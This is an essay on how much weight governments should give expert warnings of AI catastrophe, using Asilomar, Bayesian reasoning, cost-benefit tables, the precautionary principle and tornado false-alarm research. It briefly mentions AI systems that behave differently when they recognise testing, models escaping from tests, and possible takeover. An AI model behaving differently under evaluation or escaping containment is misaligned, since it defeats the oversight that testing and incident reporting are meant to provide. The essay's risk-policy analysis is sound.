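About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. They had no probability estimates, and they admitted in their final statement that the risks were very hard to assess. They sorted experiments into classes of minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and set precautions for each. A low-risk experiment might need little more than good laboratory practice, while a high-risk one needed sealed rooms. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for an extra safeguard,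 using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants ended the general pause but recommended that nobody yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. Some people outside science thought the rules too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of local residents with no expertise in the subject heard from both sides and recommended letting it resume under extra safeguards.

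The strict rules did not last long. Tests suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In one experiment designed to approximate the worst case, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than by itself. The institutes began to loosen the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by altered bacteria.

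If the precautions had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared once the rules were relaxed and laboratories dropped them. Thousands of laboratories went on to use the technique, and no epidemic followed. The feared danger from ordinary experiments was therefore almost certainly very small, and the original warning was close to a false alarm. With ozone, by contrast, serious damage had appeared before governments acted.

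People still disagree about whether the pause was a mistake. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it as an overreaction. Berg maintained that the scientists had earned public trust by raising the problem themselves. Both may be right, since the restrictions delayed some useful research by a few years but may have prevented harsher laws.

Asilomar worked partly because the scientists could test the hazard cheaply. They could use a few mice in a sealed room to find out whether an altered bacterium was infectious, and the bacterium would not behave differently because it was being watched. Tests of AI are less conclusive, because a capable system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The research also involved much less money than AI does. In 1975 most of the researchers worked at universities and depended on a few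 public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants, whereas the leading AI developers are competing companies with large private investments.

### Government action in 2026

The American government was divided over the September warnings. Trump dismissed them as a hoax, according to Common Dreams, and opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so Congress had little chance to act quickly.

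Trump's claim that the warning is a hoax implies that the risk is close to zero, while Sanders's call for a ban implies that it is large enough to justify giving up whatever superintelligence might offer. Trump's concern about China doesn't require so low an estimate, since he could accept Hubinger's 10% and still think that a Chinese lead would be worse. The public mostly puts safety first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety was more important than leading in AI and 14% said the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

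Von der Leyen invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the European Union could help them control the pace of development. She had some public support: in a Politico poll of six Western countries, between 45% (in Germany) and 51% (in Britain) favoured a pause. Véliz, the philosopher who thinks AI forecasts are mostly guesses, sees a danger in this kind of response. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may give more power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. Her objection applies to governments that let companies write the rules, and much less to independent testing, which would reduce the companies' control.

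Governments that disagree about the risk from AI could still support the same rule requiring independent testing, because the case for testing doesn't depend on a particular estimate of the danger. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% may want outsiders to test AI systems, and so may one that puts it at 15%. But a rule that isn't tied to an estimate would not become stricter if the estimate rose.

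The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and a plant whose calculated risk is higher can expect closer scrutiny. The regulator can do this because engineers share a method for calculating that risk. AI companies and governments have no shared method for calculating the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they could agree on an observable trigger, such as a model breaking out of a test, and on what a company must do when it happens.

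## How much weight a warning deserves in a decision

There is no shared method for calculating the risk from AI, so a government that hears a warning has to judge how likely the harm is, given the warning, and whether that likelihood justifies a particular measure. The experts' reliability affects how likely the harm seems, but it often doesn't change which measures are justified, because some are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities.

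### From a warning to a probability

Bayes' rule multiplies a reader's odds that a harm is real by the likelihood ratio. For a warning, this ratio is the rate at which experts warn when the harm is real, divided by the rate at which they warn when it isn't.

In a hypothetical example, a reader gives a new technology a 5% chance of causing serious harm, or odds of 1 to 19. Engineers in one field warn of 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless cases, so they are 18 times as likely to warn when the danger is real. Their warning raises the reader's odds to 18 to 19, or a chance of about 49%. Long-range forecasters in another field warn of 70% of real dangers and 35% of harmless cases, so they are only twice as likely to warn when the danger is real. Their warning raises the odds to 2 to 19, or a chance of about 9.5%.

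A warning is weak evidence of danger if the forecasters who give it also warn about a third of the technologies that turn out to be harmless. This is true even if they catch most real dangers and so would have many successful warnings to point to.

Meteorologists can measure how accurate their warnings are because tornadoes are common. About 1,200 strike the United States each year, and forecasters issue warnings for roughly seven in ten of those that observers confirm (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). About three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, but a warning that is usually wrong can still be excellent evidence. Suppose the chance of a tornado in a county during the next hour is 1 in 10,000 before a warning and 1 in 4 after it. The likelihood ratio is then over 3,000, because forecasters so rarely issue a warning on an ordinary day.

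Nobody can measure how often experts warn of extinction when the danger is real, or how often they do so when it isn't. Researchers would need several technologies that had wiped out humanity to measure the first rate, and technologies known to be harmless to measure the second. They can't conclude that a technology is harmless just because it hasn't killed everyone yet.

Mazur found that 58% of warnings proved valid, but that figure can't replace either the share of real dangers that experts warned about or the share of harmless technologies they warned about. Suppose experts issued ten true warnings and ten false ones. If there were 12 real dangers and 1,000 harmless technologies in that period, experts were about 83 times as likely to warn about a real danger as about a harmless technology. If there were 100 of each, this likelihood ratio is 1, and a warning wouldn't change the odds that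 a technology was dangerous.

A reader can work backwards from a conclusion to see how much weight they gave the warnings. Someone who gave AI extinction a 1% chance before September 2026 and then adopted Hubinger's 10% has assumed that the warnings were 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who started at 5% has assumed a ratio of only about 2. A ratio of 11 seems high for warnings from colleagues who had read the same arguments and could easily share a mistake. A ratio of 2 seems reasonable, though that is also a judgement.

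### From a probability to an action

Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss a measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. A government that wants the best result on average should act when

p × L × e > C

The government should act when p, the probability of the harm, is greater than C / (L × e), the cost of the measure divided by the avertable loss. This threshold is 1% for a measure that costs 1% of the avertable loss, and 20% for one that costs 20%.

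| In the invented example | Probability of harm | Measure costing 1% of the avertable loss | Measure costing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody warns | 5% | Act | Don't act |
| The forecasters warn | 9.5% | Act | Don't act |
| The engineers warn | 49% | Act | Act |

Either warning justifies the cheap measure, but only the engineers' warning justifies the expensive one. Weak deference can therefore be enough to support cheap measures but not expensive ones.

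The cheap measure in the top row of the table was already worth taking before anyone warned. A warning changes a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the probability before the warning and the probability after it. The forecasters' warning therefore changes decisions only about measures that cost between 5% and 9.5% of the avertable loss, while the engineers' warning does so for measures that cost between 5% and 49%.

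The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that a regulator should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against harm multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss. In the example, the odds against harm are 19. Using the expensive measure needlessly loses its price, 20. Failing to use it when the danger is real loses 80, which is the 100 it would have saved minus its price. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed 19 × 20/80, or 4.75, to justify the expensive measure. Only the engineers' ratio of 18 does, since the forecasters' ratio is 2. For the cheap measure the required ratio is 0.19, so the regulator should go ahead even if the evidence is mildly reassuring.

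In Kaivanto's analysis, people who have stopped trusting scientists altogether treat every warning as having a ratio of 1, so only their prior beliefs and their view of the costs affect the decision. Groups that expect to bear different costs will then reach opposite conclusions, and no amount of research will make them agree.

For cases in between, he recommends waiting and monitoring, for example in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product on a small scale under supervision. The EU's AI Act required every member state to set one up by August 2026. He thinks sandboxes suit particular uses of AI but not general-purpose models. They work by keeping mistakes small, which would be little help if a catastrophe could begin during the test.

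### Putting numbers on two AI measures

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this kind of expected-value reasoning to AI. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output of about $85,000 per person.

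His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Neither figure counts the benefit to future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) puts his minimum recommendation, 1% of output, at more than $310 billion a year.

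Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output to face a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that was the ideal amount. The weakest part of his calculation is the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. He finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

The table applies the same value of life to two measures, using invented costs and effects. The first measure would require companies to report incidents to a regulator, such as a model breaking out of a test. The second is a ten-year halt to training models more capable than today's best. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion.

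| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Worth taking if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Halt that every country obeys | $15 trillion | 50% | 0.9% |
| Halt that only American companies obey | $15 trillion | 5% | 9% |

If the probability of extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, as superforecasters estimated in 2022, only reporting is justified. At Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, a worldwide halt is also justified, and at Hubinger's 10%, so is a halt by the United States alone. These estimates cover different periods, and a halt doesn't prevent a catastrophe that would come after it ends unless researchers use the time to make AI safer. Still, the probability needed to justify a halt changes tenfold depending on which countries comply, so a government needs to know about foreign compliance as much as about the probability of catastrophe.

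It also depends on what people would give up. About three million Americans die each year. If a halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 300,000 more people would die over the decade, a loss of $3 trillion, and the threshold for a worldwide halt would rise only from 0.9% to 1.1%. If AI would have halved the death rate throughout the decade, the halt would lead to 15 million more deaths, a loss of $150 trillion, and the threshold would be nearly 10%. These losses are probably overstated, because they value each life at $10 million, the figure for an average American, and most of the people who die are old.

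Economists' models differ on the benefits for the same reason. In an earlier model, Jones asked what one-off risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10% growth a year. The acceptable risk was about one in three if extra wealth keeps adding a fair amount to well-being, but 2% or less if its value falls off faster. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even in the second case. In the main case of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task is worth developing only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. They assume that well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become, and the result can reverse without that assumption.

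People who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still disagree about whether to halt a technology, because they expect different medical benefits from it or place different value on the wealth it could bring.

Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor first published their essay, raised a further difficulty. The rule requires the probability of harm without the measure, but forecasters usually don't state what precautions their published estimates assume. Astronomers who were sure of deflecting any asteroid would put the risk of extinction from an impact near zero, and it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. With AI, it is unclear what a world without precautions would look like, because companies work on making models controllable in order to sell them. Forecasters can give estimates for a specified policy,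 much as LEAP's experts gave them for specified rates of progress, so Sharpe went too far in concluding that this difficulty makes the probabilities useless.

### The precautionary principle

Some people would rather apply the precautionary principle than depend on a probability. The principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s and now has more than twenty definitions, which Kaivanto sorts by strength.

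The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This is compatible with the cost-loss rule and supports incident reporting. It supports a halt only if the halt is cost-effective, which is disputed.

A group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up a strong version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It drops the reference to cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. An even stronger version, from 2002, forbids an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Neither AI companies nor any other industry could meet that standard, so applying it to AI would require halting development.

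The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against creating any risk forbids the precaution along with the activity. A halt to frontier training might delay a cancer drug or hand the lead to a less careful developer, and its supporters can't prove that it won't. Incident reporting carries smaller risks, such as discouraging companies from looking for incidents or revealing a weakness to hackers.

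Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable because people notice only some of the dangers. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. They can easily overlook patients who die because nobody invented a drug, since those deaths don't make the news.

This is a strong objection to the principle as a universal rule. It is weaker against a version limited to catastrophes, and Sunstein defends a similar version in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He considers cases where people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. One option is maximin, choosing the course whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between a gamble that pays $100 or gets you shot and one that pays $50 or gets you a slap on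 the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it makes sense to take the second.

Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls, accepts maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad) under three conditions: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about the gains they would forgo, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The threat must also be credible. Incident reporting easily meets the condition about gains, because it gives up little. A halt to AI development fails it because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health and wealth.

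Sunstein argues that a society that spent heavily on each of 10, 20 or 1,000 uncertain catastrophes could have nothing left for harms that are 90% likely. Gardiner's examples included genetically modified crops, which now look like a poor case for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn more.

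In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor with a maximin case for regulating AI. He argues that experts can base their estimates on precedents for each step of a disaster, such as AI systems that already misbehave and more capable species that have driven others extinct. He also cites a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Jones reports that the survey's median was 5% or 10% depending on the question, so Tokson used the higher result.

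Maximin supports the modest law Tokson had in mind, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements. It offers less support for a halt. The worst outcome of continuing is extinction, but a halt could also end in extinction if someone trained a dangerous system in secret. When two options have the same worst case, maximin doesn't favor either, and the decision depends on how likely each worst case is.

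### Policies that work across many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think a guess can't justify restricting people's freedom. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, another reader of AI Snake Oil, replied that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The invented costs used above show why he has a point.

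| Risk of extinction | Net benefit of incident reporting | Net benefit of a worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | –$0.7 billion | –$15 trillion |
| 1% | +$33 billion | +$2 trillion |
| 10% | +$339 billion | +$155 trillion |

Reporting is acceptable at every estimate of the risk, because at worst it wastes less than a billion dollars, while a halt could waste $15 trillion. But it can be far from the best policy if the risk turns out to be high. At a risk of 10%, a government that chose only reporting would miss more than 99% of the benefit of a halt.

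Governments can revise their decisions. They could use reports to track how often models escape from tests and whether the rate is rising, and tighten the rules in response. This is a good argument for starting with cheap measures that produce information, but a weaker one if the danger is close. Christiano thinks a takeover could come within three years, and a reporting system might take most of that time to set up and reveal a trend.

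### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Multiplying probability by loss works badly when the loss has no limit. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some reasoning about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Some people count the loss from extinction as not only the present lives it would end but also every future life it would prevent.

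Suppose that 100 billion trillion people could live in the future. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion trillion then saves 100 lives on average, and at $10 million a life, a government should pay $1 billion for it. Almost any proposal could be justified this way, because nobody can show that it lowers the probability by less than that.

Nobody can show that the effect is in the right direction either, as with the dropped pencil that Ord and colleagues discussed. One more safety inspector might increase the risk as much as he reduces it, if his approval makes a company careless. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible excludes many such cases, and a ceiling on well-being like Growiec and Prettner's stops the loss from growing without limit. Both remedies are somewhat arbitrary, since someone has to decide how credible a threat must be and how high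 to set the ceiling.

The problem doesn't justify ignoring people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, or even 1%. Those probabilities aren't tiny, and Jones gets his large figures while counting only people alive now. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic steps. They object that nobody has good evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 0.01%. At 0.01%, the halt in the table is a very expensive mistake.

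### What false alarms do to later warnings

Cheap precautions are worth taking even against unlikely risks, so false alarms will be frequent. If a government acts whenever a risk exceeds 1%, up to 99 in 100 of its precautions may prove unnecessary, even though each decision was right. But if false alarms lead people to stop responding to warnings, these precautions could do more harm than is first apparent.

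Much of the evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings comes from tornadoes, and it is mixed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, then compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. They had no data on how people responded to the warnings, so the link to behaviour is an inference.

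Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real warning, what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they didn't seem to know that their warnings were less accurate. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how false alarms would put people off if they don't notice them, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

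In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. But on average about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and in nearly a third of cases all of them had. The surveys could easily have missed an effect because they had so few counties with accurate warnings for comparison.

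PreventionWeb calls an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn the first evidence that false alarms make people less likely to comply with weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against this effect, because reducing false alarms did not significantly increase compliance. The experiment's more useful finding, reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), is that people trusted and followed warnings more when these included a probability.

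Explaining false alarms also seems to help. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, advises that response to the next warning usually doesn't fall if the public understands why the last one was wrong, though repeated false alarms do more damage than a single one. It compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. People may also call a forecast false when it was largely right. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. The damage on shore depended on tides and the shape of the coast, so someone whose street stayed dry might well have thought the warning exaggerated.

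Trainor and colleagues cite research by Joseph Ripberger and others in which tornadoes that arrived without a warning also reduced trust in the weather service. An expert who keeps quiet about a 10% risk to protect the credibility of later warnings could lose that credibility anyway.

The tornado results may not carry over to AI. People in Alabama can see within an hour whether a tornado has come, and they get many chances to learn how good the warnings are. An AI warning with no deadline never becomes a clear false alarm. If a warning does have a deadline, it can look like a false alarm once the date passes, even if it was reasonable. If people are still in control of AI in September 2029, that won't refute Christiano's 15% estimate, but many people will probably remember it as a failed prediction.
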